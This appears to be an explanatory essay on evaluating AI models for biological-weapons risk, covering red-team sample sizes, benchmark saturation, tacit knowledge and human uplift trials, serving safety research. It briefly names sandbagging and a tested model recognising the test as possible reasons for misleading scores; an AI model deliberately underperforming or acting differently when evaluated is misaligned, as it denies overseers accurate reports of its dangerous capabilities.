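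Failing ProtocolQA alone would be weak evidence of safety because an attacker can look up the correct procedure, so the test does not meet the necessity condition. The model also failed TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures are not online, which makes the case for safety stronger. But OpenAI did not publish the scores that would have counted as High, and METR reports that the company declined to share them when METR asked. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how large the margin of safety was.

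METR's review had limits. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. By OpenAI's own count, it adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. The review also left out the possibility that a better-resourced group, such as a biology start-up, might substantially retrain the model and publish the result.

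Another reason OpenAI released gpt-oss was that other downloadable models already performed about as well on most of the biology tests. This supports the claim that the release added little danger, but not the claim that the model is harmless. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually become very dangerous without any single release looking like a large step.

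### How many clean results are enough

Some tests look for a rare event, such as a harmful answer that appears once in hundreds of attempts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much testers learn from never seeing one. If a model has probability p of producing harmful output on each of n independent attempts, the chance of a clean result, with no harmful output, is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench test, a model with a 1% rate of harmful output has only a 0.5% chance of a clean result, while a model with a 0.1% rate has a 59% chance.

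The number of prompts needed rises quickly as the harm becomes rarer:

| True rate of harmful output | Prompts needed to keep the chance of a clean result below 5% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Public tests are therefore large enough to provide useful evidence about common failures but far too small for rare ones. Rare failures can still matter, because an attacker who makes a thousand attempts with a model that succeeds once in a thousand has about a 63% chance of at least one success. This helps only an attacker who can recognise the success, which is usually easier with software than with a biological plan.

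Even these numbers hold only if the prompts are independent. Testers often write many variations on one template, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. If prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, 520 prompts provide only as much information as about 153 independent ones. Kaur also counts an expert's whole session as a single trial, however many questions it contains, because each question depends on the earlier answers.

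When harm is rare, improving the test procedure can achieve more than adding prompts. Suppose a skilled team can get harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team tries a model once and fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If the team could instead get harmful output from 85% of acceptable models, the odds would fall by a factor of only 1.5. The team's success rate against dangerous models is the same in both cases, so that rate alone isn't enough to determine how much a failure lowers the odds.

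To estimate the 90%, the team needs a positive control, which is a model already known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability. Without that rate, nobody can estimate P(F | D) in Bayes' rule. The control can still mislead if the model under test recognises the test and the control does not.

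Kaur's mathematics is standard, and the harm rates are assumptions rather than measurements. The calculations apply more directly to rare harmful outputs than to an exam such as VCT, where a larger sample mainly makes the average score more precise. In both cases, adding questions does not make up for choosing the wrong ones. Even thousands of harmless answers cannot be used to put a limit on harm outside the test unless there is reason to think the test resembles real use.

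### The cost of a false rule-out

SecureBio's view that overlooking a dangerous model is far worse than guarding a harmless one is in tension with its defence of benchmarks as a cheap way to rule out danger. The worse it would be to wrongly declare a model safe, the stronger the evidence of safety needs to be, and failure on a cheap benchmark run with standard prompts may not be strong enough. SecureBio partly concedes this when it writes that rule-outs are only as good as the elicitation behind them.

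Kaur offers a way to calculate how much evidence of safety is enough to release a model. If releasing a dangerous model is L times as bad as a needless delay, a developer should release only when the odds of danger are at most 1 to L. In the illustrative example, the models that failed the test with good elicitation included 10 dangerous ones for every 480 harmless ones, or odds of 1 to 48. Those odds would justify release if releasing a dangerous model were 40 times as bad as a needless delay, but not if it were 100 times as bad. With weak elicitation, the odds are 1 to 8, which would justify release only if releasing a dangerous model were at most eight times as bad.

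Missing a dangerous model is worse than guarding a harmless one, but that does not justify every precaution, because the prior probability that a model is dangerous also matters. The test in the example would flag about 190 dangerous models and 320 harmless ones. If missing a dangerous model is 100 times worse than guarding a harmless one, guarding all 510 is clearly worthwhile. But suppose only one model in 1,000 is dangerous. The same test would then raise about 400 false alarms to catch that one model, and guarding all the harmless models would be worse than missing the dangerous one. Someone who thinks AI-enabled attacks are very unlikely can therefore agree with SecureBio that misses are worse than false alarms and still object to guarding every model that a test does not show to be safe.

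## What a test still shows once models pass it

Passing a test is evidence of danger only to the extent that harmless models fail it. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that 95% of the dangerous models and 40% of the harmless ones pass. Then 190 dangerous models and 320 harmless ones pass, so a model that passes has about a 37% chance of being dangerous, up from 20%. A pass multiplies the odds of danger by about 2.4 and a fail divides them by 12, so a fail is stronger evidence of safety than a pass is of danger.

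As models get better at biology exams, more of the harmless ones pass too. Once 95% of both groups pass, the passes come from 190 dangerous models and 760 harmless ones, so the probability that a passing model is dangerous stays at 20%. This problem is called saturation, and it occurs when models score so near the maximum that a test no longer separates them. A fail is equally uninformative in this example, because 5% of both groups fail. But if no dangerous model ever failed, a fail would still show that a model is harmless. A saturated test can therefore still rule out danger, although few new models will fail it.

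### How quickly the tests filled up

In early 2023, models scored below human experts on most published biology benchmarks. Ho and Berg plotted the scores, many of them collected by Justen, in June 2025. By then, models had clearly overtaken the experts and were approaching the maximum score on most of the tests. WMDP and LAB-Bench were largely saturated. VCT was not, although the top model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8% compared with the virologists' 22.1%.

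Anthropic called VCT saturated because models had passed the expert average. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake, since a model scoring 43.8% still misses more than half the marks, and faulty questions could not plausibly account for all the missing marks. Once a model passes the experts, its developer can no longer argue that it knows less than a specialist, but the test can still distinguish better models from worse ones until scores approach the highest achievable score.

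In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model scored 52.0% on VCT, higher than every virologist who had taken the test and every other model SecureBio had tried. It also scored 64.7% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers work with pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse, again beating all the human specialists. The 96 questions in World Class Biology are meant to be harder still, because they require knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Experts score below 15% on it, according to a note by SecureBio's Ben Mueller published with Donoughe's *When AI outgrows our best scientists*.

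| Test | Experts | Recent model |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22.1% (average) | 52.0% (GPT-5.5, pre-release) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% (median) | 56.2% (GPT-5.5, pre-release) |
| World Class Biology | Under 15% | 53.2% (GPT-5.5, pre-release) |
| ProtocolQA, short answers | 54% (OpenAI's expert baseline) | 43.8% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |

Other reports give higher figures. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, published by Hindustan Times in May 2026, puts the latest models at 55% to 61% on VCT. The difference may be due to newer models or a different selection of questions.

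Judging by OpenAI's score for GPT-5.3-Codex, ProtocolQA is the only test in the table that could still help rule out dangerous capabilities in a leading model. Even a low score would be weak evidence, because an attacker can look up the correct procedure. Only a small or old model, or one whose developer had removed the relevant knowledge, would now score low enough on WMDP to rule out such capabilities. The problem extends beyond biology. A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, recalls that it was already hard in early 2025 to set upper limits on models' abilities using fixed benchmarks.

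### Other causes of a ceiling

Scores can level off before models have mastered a subject. If 12 of a test's 300 answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 96%. A model that scores 99% has given at least nine wrong answers that match the key, which suggests that it has been exposed to the key. Nobody knows what a model that answered every VCT question correctly would score, because the questions are so specialised that, as Ho and Berg note, they approach the limits of what experts agree on.

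Poorly written multiple-choice options push scores up. A model that knows 60% of the answers will score about 80% if odd wording lets it rule out two of the four options on the remaining questions and it guesses between the other two. SecureBio warns that models may be getting better at picking up such patterns, a skill that has little to do with helping anyone in a laboratory.

Questions can also leak into training data. Developers train models on much of the internet, including published tests and, as *Thoughts on causal isolation of AI evaluation benchmarks* points out, the solutions people post online. A model can then recall an answer without being able to work it out. Testers can check for this by keeping some questions private and comparing scores on the private and public sets. They can also put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in the test files so that developers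 can filter those files out of their training data. A model that reproduces the string has probably seen the files. The filter misses copies of the questions that leave out the string.

Leakage probably explains only part of the rise in scores, because models have also overtaken experts on SecureBio's private tests. *What Actually Keeps an AI Benchmark Useful?*, from Engineer's Codex, summarises a study of 60 general language benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation. Keeping the questions private did not protect a benchmark from saturation once the researchers allowed for its age.

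Refusals make scores harder to compare. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test but outscored GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered. SecureBio's corrected scores leave out refused questions, and the remaining ones may be easier, so the order of the top models is uncertain. Counting every refusal as a failure would also be misleading, because on a test of using specialised biological software, GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then completed part of it anyway.

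### Whether a saturated test can still inform

SecureBio claims that "even saturated evals can be meaningful indicators", but leaves the argument for a separate post. The claim is hard to defend for a test's overall score, because a pass that nearly every model achieves should barely change our estimate of how likely a model is to be dangerous. It is easier to defend for individual questions.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

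P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply success rises with ability. The information that a question provides about a model's ability is a<sup>2</sup>P(1 − P). This is greatest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. At a 98% chance, the same question provides about a thirteenth as much. The overall score on a saturated test therefore comes mostly from questions that no longer matter, but a few hard ones may still separate the models.

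*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that many benchmark tasks were no longer informative but a group of harder tasks still distinguished between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers think are relevant to real risks. This supports SecureBio's claim for part of a test, though the link between those tasks and real risk is still a theory.

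The questions that remain hard need checking, since some may have wrong answers in the key. Item response theory also helps here, because stronger models do better on a hard question but no better, or even worse, on one with a wrong key. Dropping the uninformative questions loses little information. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* analyses more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks and reports predicting models' performance from 1–3% of them.

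Testers can also use a saturated test to spot models that need investigating. If a leading model suddenly did badly on WMDP, the likely explanations would be refusals, filtered training data or sandbagging.

### The case for harder tests

Developers usually respond to a pass by making the next test somewhat harder. With this approach, models could pass every available test while decision-makers still think the evidence too weak to justify expensive safeguards. If a model were dangerous by then, nobody would have a test ready that could persuade decision-makers. Advocates of harder tests therefore want sceptics and decision-makers to agree first on a result that would justify such safeguards. Researchers would then build a test that could produce that result, probably a demanding laboratory trial with beginners.

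Careful work can make even a written test last longer. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* says GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, lasted two years because many experts reviewed each question and tried to answer questions outside their own fields. The METR researcher dates GPQA's saturation about a year earlier, so its lifespan depends on what counts as saturation.

Effort alone cannot keep tests useful once models know more than the people writing the questions. Donoughe points out that experts can then no longer supply reliable answers. He suggests asking models to predict the results of new experiments, then running the experiments to check the predictions. This works less well for testing judgement or original ideas, whose value may take years to become clear.

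Failing a test also does little to rule out danger if the test is harder than the real obstacle. Someone trying to reproduce a known pathogen may need none of the rare knowledge in World Class Biology, so a model that failed it could still be dangerous. The test is better suited to a threat model in which specialists try to create something new. Developers therefore need some tests that are only as hard as each bottleneck, even if harder tests give more impressive evidence of ability.

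### Keeping a continuous record

Replacing a test makes it hard to compare new models with old ones unless some models take both. Suppose model A scores 50% on the old test and 10% on the new one, while model B scores 90% and 50%. For both models, the odds of a correct answer are nine times lower on the new test. If model C then scores 90% on the new test, its odds there are 9 to 1, which corresponds to 81 to 1, or about 99%, on the old test. Scores on the old test would rise 40 points from A to B but only nine from B to C, although the odds improved ninefold both times.

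SecureBio argues that overlaps like this can give an unbroken series of measurements even though each test stays useful for only a few generations of models. In June 2026 it published a dashboard that covers nine developers over more than three years and includes a combined index of biological capability. The links between tests are most reliable when testers introduce the new test before scores on the old one reach their ceiling, and they depend on both tests measuring the same ability.

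The resulting line has no natural unit. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* compares benchmark scores to reflections in a funhouse mirror, which stretch some parts of a model's ability and compress others. The line may therefore steepen because of the scale, and a continuous record alone is not enough to identify the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

### Safeguards after the rule-out is lost

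A developer that can no longer show that its model is harmless can apply the safeguards it would use for a dangerous one. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes software that detects and blocks suspicious biological queries, account monitoring, and programmes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that vet users before granting access to advanced capabilities. The heads of all three companies have also asked Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders (The Decoder, *AI can now coach amateur virologists*), a safeguard that would not depend on any model's test score.

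Anthropic's reasoning has changed accordingly. In July 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5 as capable of helping with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones. It judged that the model posed no more of this kind of risk than the earlier Mythos 5, and gave it the same ASL-3 protections as Claude Opus 4.8. Comparing a model with an earlier one avoids having to prove either harmless, but it requires tests that can still distinguish between strong models, because two models scoring near the maximum would look equally risky even if one were much more capable.

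The conclusion that models fall below the next threshold is also becoming harder to defend. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a system card from June 2026, concludes that Mythos 5 does not cross the threshold for new weapons, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Applying safeguards as a precaution at the lower threshold therefore gives developers time to build better tests for the higher one, but the safeguards also block some questions from legitimate biologists.

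### Troubleshooting and the sceptic

Passing a test of practical troubleshooting should usually raise a sceptic's estimate of a model's danger more than passing a test of textbook biology. If almost every model passes the textbook test, someone who gives a model a 5% chance of being dangerous has little reason to change that estimate when it passes. If 90% of dangerous models but only 30% of harmless ones would pass the troubleshooting test, a pass should raise the estimate to about 14%.

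Nobody has measured those rates, but VCT is arguably the more selective test, because virologists with internet access found it so difficult. The usual pass mark is less impressive because GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, already matched the median virologist, as Cai says in a talk for SecureBio, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. Anyone who considers GPT-4o harmless should therefore want to see a score well above the expert average before concluding that a newer model is much more dangerous. Cai also notes that VCT covers only single-turn conversations, whereas a beginner would need help over many exchanges.

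How much sceptics should change their minds also depends on why they are sceptical. Someone who thinks a model only repeats what a search engine would find should take a high VCT score seriously. Ho and Berg argue that people who stress tacit knowledge should also change their view somewhat, because not all tacit knowledge is bodily skill. Someone who thinks attackers fail because they lack manual skill or a laboratory should barely change their view after either test, since neither measures those obstacles.

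In a laboratory trial, the non-profit Active Site found no significant uplift among 153 people with little biology experience, and one of its researchers told Hindustan Times that the models often gave plausible but wrong answers. A later analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio and RAND, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, found frequent incorrect advice and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. A model that answers an expert's well-posed question can evidently still mislead a beginner, so a VCT pass is weaker evidence of practical help than it looks. But sceptics cannot attribute the whole result to the participants' lack of manual skill, and developers can improve a model's advice much faster than a beginner can learn to work at a bench.

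## Tacit knowledge as a barrier

Many people who doubt that AI models add much to the risk of a biological attack argue that nobody writes down the hardest part of laboratory work. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher of science. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he argued that science depends on explicit information and also on conceptual and sensory knowledge, which he called tacit knowledge.

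In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2001) describes how scientists in Russia had measured, 20 years earlier, how slowly sapphire loses energy when it vibrates. Western scientists tried for years to repeat the measurements and succeeded only in the summer of 1999. Collins attributes at least some of the delay to a failure to pass on know-how.

In Collins's account, people acquire such know-how by trial and error or by working beside someone who already has it. Kathleen Vogel applies this to biological weapons in *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal. She reports that people who write protocols usually assume a competent reader who can troubleshoot and adapt the method. A beginner using the same protocol lacks the knowledge the writer took for granted.

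### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins complained that Polanyi made tacit knowledge "seem more mysterious than it is" (quoted in Kiesling 2010, *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*). He divided it into three kinds according to what stops people putting it into words. Biosecurity researchers use a similar division. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, an October 2026 essay by Jia, Bostock and Mak for SecureBio, distinguishes weak, somatic and communal tacit knowledge.

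Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but that is hard to find in writing. A baker may know that her dough needs less water on humid days but never have told anyone because nobody asked. A text test can measure this kind of knowledge, because a good question prompts an expert to put it into words. VCT's questions about failed experiments draw on it, and Li and colleagues claim that WMDP also covers some of it, such as troubleshooting knowledge.

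Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as feeling when to stop kneading. A model can describe how finished dough feels, and a text test can check that description, but not whether a reader will knead the dough correctly. Even a perfect score on questions about manual technique is therefore not evidence that a user could perform the technique.

Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a team, and no member has all of it. Vogel notes that researchers disagree about what it consists of. Some treat it as the sum of what the members know, which someone could collect and reassemble. Others describe something new that develops through long collaboration and cannot be divided among individuals. If the first group is right, a model that had learned from many specialists could have much of this knowledge, and a broad enough set of questions could test for it. If the second is right, questions written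 by individual experts would miss it.

A text-based test can miss even weak tacit knowledge, because experts stop noticing their own skills. Vogel quotes David Gooding, who studied how scientists work, as saying that skills "drop out of the account" once scientists have mastered them. An expert writing test questions will therefore tend to ask about problems she remembers struggling with and leave out those she now avoids without thinking, which a beginner would still run into.

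### Programmes that had the documents

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, has made the most detailed historical case that tacit knowledge is a barrier. Her paper *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes an anthrax weapon that Soviet scientists designed in Russia for production at a plant in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan. The plant received samples and extensive protocols but took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the Russian facility came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the plant took three additional years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

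Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014) estimates that the Soviet programme as a whole cost $35 billion over about 60 years, yet its work on engineered pathogens never got beyond the exploratory stage. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) finds that organisational and other intangible obstacles similarly constrained small programmes, including that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

Aum is the closer comparison for a terrorist group. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera writes that the cult had about $1 billion and that its specialists included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. Cult members sprayed what they believed was anthrax from a rooftop in Tokyo but harmed nobody. Olvera attributes the failure to errors at several stages by people who had scientific training but no experience of the particular work.

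Vogel's main example is a peaceful experiment from 2002, in which virologists at the State University of New York made poliovirus from commercially available materials. Its publication alarmed policymakers. Vogel reports that one step depended on learning to recognise visual and other sensory cues. Specialists in the virus found that skill hard to learn, and people without it failed to repeat the experiment, even with free access to the materials and written protocols.

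### What the cases prove about an AI adviser

These cases are good evidence that documents and money are not enough. But an AI model, unlike a document, can answer questions. The staff at Stepnogorsk made progress once they could ask the designers for help, which suggests that a knowledgeable adviser would have been very useful to them. The case does not show how much of the designers' help consisted of answers, which a model might supply, and how much consisted of showing people what to do.

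Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks demonstration is essential. She argues that some personal knowledge is unconscious, so it passes between people unnoticed during long periods of shared work. She also doubts that beginners can benefit from an AI adviser, because they cannot tell when its advice is wrong, and because even correct instructions do not give them laboratory skill or the expertise to adapt to local conditions. Wrong advice should become less of a problem as models make fewer errors, but beginners could still lack the skill and expertise even if the model never made a mistake.

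The three years of adaptation are better evidence for the sceptics than the failure before the designers arrived. If people who had the designers' help still needed that long, a chatbot is unlikely to make the work quick. But the plant was meant to produce a military weapon on a large scale, and a small group might settle for much less. The Soviet experience therefore supports the claim that local adaptation takes work, but it doesn't show how long a less ambitious project would take.

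Ben Ouagrham-Gormley responds to this objection by arguing that making a biological agent is only the first stage, and that a weapon also requires processing, larger-scale production and a means of dissemination, each with its own skills. Most assessments of AI cover only the first stage. How well her argument answers the objection depends on the threat model, because a group with modest aims may not need every stage that an army needs.

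Aum's aims were smaller, and its biological weapons programme still failed, but the cause may have been the cult more than the difficulty of biology. In Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, Aum punished failure harshly, so its staff reported false results, a problem that someone working alone would not have. A reader with laboratory experience who commented on Olvera's essay called Aum a case of "freakish incompetence" and pointed to the followers of the guru Rajneesh, who made hundreds of people in Oregon ill in 1984 with a much simpler biological attack. Incompetence cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Aum succeeded in making a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

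The record of past predictions also supports the sceptics. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that since the 1980s people have expected each new technology, including synthetic biology and gene editing, to remove the need for expertise. In *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014) quote an article that described synthetic biology as "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". They also found that six influential policy reports on biosecurity or synthetic biology never used the term "tacit knowledge".

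This record is a reason to ask for evidence that AI is different, but it doesn't prove that AI is no different. Revill and Jefferson take a middle position, arguing that information technology has already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. Vogel herself warned in her 2006 paper, *Bioweapons proliferation*, that existing ideas about tacit knowledge are insufficient for assessing the threat or designing specific policies.

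### The case that success can be described

Brent and McKelvey (2025) challenge the sceptics' argument most directly. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for RAND, they argue that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the paper, they define tacit knowledge as knowledge that is relevant to a technical project but that people cannot easily articulate, so it stops being tacit once someone puts it into words.

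Brent and McKelvey then divide the know-how that a project requires into separate capabilities, which they call "elements of success", and ask whether a model could give guidance on each. Their earlier version, from June 2025, lists acquiring materials and performing technical procedures among these elements. They argue that if a model can describe every element, there is no reason to presume that tacit knowledge will stop the user.

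Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to analysts who treat tacit knowledge as a collection of tips that better tools can turn into text. But she accepts that some of it can be made explicit, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much stays tacit and whether that is enough to stop a project. Dividing the work into elements cannot settle this, because the list includes only what someone has managed to describe, and if Gooding is right, experts unknowingly leave out some of their most important skills.

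Brent and McKelvey cite as a historical example Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb for his 2011 attack. He had no real scientific training and learned demanding chemistry largely from the internet. They assert that his work was more complex than the molecular biology and cell culture used in work with animal viruses. This comparison is the weakest part of the argument, because living organisms can become contaminated, die or change in ways that chemicals do not. Aum succeeded with sarin but failed with anthrax, which is another reason to doubt that skill in chemistry predicts success in biology.

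Breivik's notes also describe choosing between alternatives and repeatedly solving unexpected problems, which is close to what Collins calls learning by doing. The case is therefore better evidence that a determined person can acquire tacit knowledge without a teacher than that such a person doesn't need it. It is also a single success, and people who try something similar and give up rarely leave a record.

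Breivik did all this without a language model. If people like him can already teach themselves the necessary skills from ordinary websites, the danger is greater than the sceptics think, but the uplift from AI could be small. Brent and McKelvey need further evidence to show that AI makes a difference.

That evidence consists of conversations with three 2024 models: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Brent and McKelvey report that the models gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from commercially obtained synthetic DNA. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons, and they call for tests that cover all the elements of success.

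Vogel also used poliovirus as her example, which makes the disagreement unusually clear. She reports that people with accurate written protocols failed at the bench, while Brent and McKelvey report that models can produce accurate guidance. Both can be true. A conversation allows follow-up questions and help with mistakes, which may be what Vogel's unsuccessful replicators lacked. But Brent and McKelvey's conversations test only whether the guidance is accurate, not whether a beginner can use it. Vogel's evidence doesn't settle the matter for today's beginners either, because a newer technique could make an old skill unnecessary even if no one had put that skill into words.

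### Which skills take years to learn

Jia and colleagues, who draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio, think participants in the debate usually treat very different skills as one barrier. They order these skills by how long they take to learn. The last column of the table shows how the distinction between weak and somatic knowledge applies to each skill.

| Skill | Learning time, from Jia and colleagues | What a text test can check |
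|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without | Whether a model can describe the technique |
| Completing a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months | Whether a model can plan the work |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months | Much of it, if the user can describe or photograph the result |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years | The reasoning, but not the experiments on site |
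| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years | Part of it, using experts' unpublished experience |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for beginners. But they claim that the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, which people can learn from widely available resources, often within weeks, and that many protocols tolerate a fair amount of error. If they are right, much of the sceptics' evidence concerns skills that the simplest attack doesn't need.

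The argument depends mostly on the claim about the simplest path, which is hard for outsiders to check because a public essay can hardly describe that path. Readers have to trust people with years of laboratory experience that no step requires more than basic skill. Gooding's warning applies to these people too, since experienced scientists may underestimate how much they once had to learn.

Olvera describes the basics very differently. She writes that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to transfer small volumes of liquid correctly, and compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn from a mentor. The reader who criticised her account of Aum also thought this was exaggerated, and wrote that basic coordination is enough for the vast majority of solutions. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because someone could make 50 attempts in a few days. It would matter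 more if each attempt used up scarce material or if mistakes took a week to show up.

Jia and colleagues argue that basic skills are common, citing the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, an international engineering biology competition, each year. An earlier paper by Marris and colleagues, *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, reports that the practices of iGEM teams and amateur biologists contradict, or at least complicate, the belief that biology has become easy. Students usually work with teachers, in equipped laboratories, on projects that others have checked. The figures show that many people can learn the techniques, but not that one of them could complete a long project alone.

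### From single skills to a whole project

Suppose a project has ten independent steps and a trained student succeeds at each one 90% of the time. The student has only about a 35% chance of completing all ten on the first try. If the student notices each failure and can attempt each step up to three times, the chance rises to about 99%. But if failures go unnoticed until the end, the student can't repeat just the step that failed, and each full run still has about a 35% chance of success.

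Basic manual skill can therefore be enough for a long project, as Jia and colleagues suggest, but only if the person notices mistakes and has the time and materials to try again. Recognising failure is thus more important than it looks in a list of skills. An AI adviser could plausibly help with this if the sign of failure is visible and the user thinks to mention it.

Even this may understate what a model could contribute. Many of the skills that people learn fastest are manual, and chatbots help least with those. Diagnosing unfamiliar failures takes people years to learn, but much of the work is asking questions and reasoning about the answers, and models already outscore virologists on written versions of it. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre, goes further, claiming that language models can substitute for previously tacit knowledge acquired over decades. Someone might then learn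 the quickest manual skills in a few weeks of practice and rely on a model for the diagnosis.

This is the most worrying reading of the evidence, but it depends on models being reliable where reliable advice is hardest to find. Undocumented failures are missing from most of the text that models learn from, and beginners are least able to spot bad advice about them.

The barrier also depends on who the attacker is. The somatic barrier matters most for complete beginners. Anthropic's threat model covers people with basic technical training, including science graduates, many of whom already have the manual skills at the lower end of the scale. For them, the important question is whether a model can replace an experienced colleague.

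### What the argument predicts for a laboratory trial

If the sceptics are right about bodily skill, participants with AI should be better than the control group at choosing a method, planning the work and working out why something failed, but little better at handling materials. A trial that records only who finishes could miss this pattern, so researchers need to record results at each step and the number of attempts. AI may still help a little with handling, because someone who understands a mistake can practise the right movement sooner. It could help more if participants use a system that monitors the work on video and corrects them as they go. Olvera reports that this is already happening in some settings.

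If Brent and McKelvey are right that models can put the elements of success into words, and that words are enough to succeed, the effect should be larger, and people with AI should complete the whole task more often, including the physical steps.

Jia and colleagues' account leads to a different prediction. If people can learn basic techniques in weeks without AI, many participants in the control group should manage the easy steps too, given enough time. The trial might then find little uplift even though beginners can do the task. Suppose 60% of the control group and 63% of the AI group succeed at a step in one trial, while 2% and 2.1% succeed in another. The uplift ratio is 1.05 in both, but only the second result supports the claim that lack of skill stops beginners. The control group's success rate is therefore the first thing to check when a trial finds no uplift.

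## Trials that score written plans

A planning trial tests how well people can plan an attack in writing. Researchers give one group internet access and another group internet access plus an AI model, then ask everyone to write a plan or protocol. Specialists grade what they write against a rubric, which lists what a good answer must contain and how many points each part earns. Unlike an exam such as VCT, this design includes the user, who has to decide what to ask the model and which answers to trust.

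Few developers run these trials. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a trial with human participants only for Anthropic, although OpenAI had run one on the older GPT-4. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) attributes most of the expense to security and the number of participants and hours required. It adds that each repetition exposes a new group of people to dangerous information.

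### Three trials

The earliest of the three main trials used chatbots from summer 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, describes 12 teams of three researchers playing attackers. The teams were divided among four scenarios, including a doomsday cult and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two unnamed chatbots. The chatbots did not measurably improve the plans, and no team wrote a plan good enough to act on. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of the time.

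In OpenAI's trial, individuals did five short tasks, one for each stage from the first idea to the release of an agent. Each task concerned a different agent, so nobody could combine the answers into one weapon. OpenAI gave GPT-4 to a randomly chosen half of the participants and found what it called "at most a mild uplift".

For the Claude Opus 4 trial of May 2025, Anthropic recruited people through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor and asked each person to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants who had Claude could also use its extended reasoning and research tools.

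| | Mouton and colleagues | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 teams of three researchers | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students | Groups of 8 to 10 people |
| Safeguards on the model | On | Off for biologists, on for students | Off |
| Time allowed | Up to 80 hours each, over seven weeks | Five hours | Up to two days |
| Main score | Viability, from 1 to 9 | Accuracy, from 1 to 10 | Percentage on a rubric |
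| Result | 3.52 without AI, 3.30 with it | AI added 0.88 points for biologists and 0.25 for students | 25% without AI, 42% with Sonnet 4, 63% with Opus 4 |

The two results from 2024 describe models that developers replaced long ago. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents the Opus 4 result as an update to RAND's and credits better models for the change. Better models probably explain much of it, but Anthropic also removed the safeguards, used a different rubric and tested individuals instead of teams. Anthropic's comparison of its own models is more convincing. Under the same updated rubric, uplift rose from 1.53 times for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 2.53 times for Opus 4.

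### When one error ruins a plan

A rubric adds up points, so it can give a high score to a plan that would fail because one essential step doesn't work. Suppose a rubric gives equal marks for 20 steps. A plan that gets 19 of them right but makes a fatal mistake in the other would score 95% and fail. A plan with small, repairable flaws throughout might score 60% and succeed.

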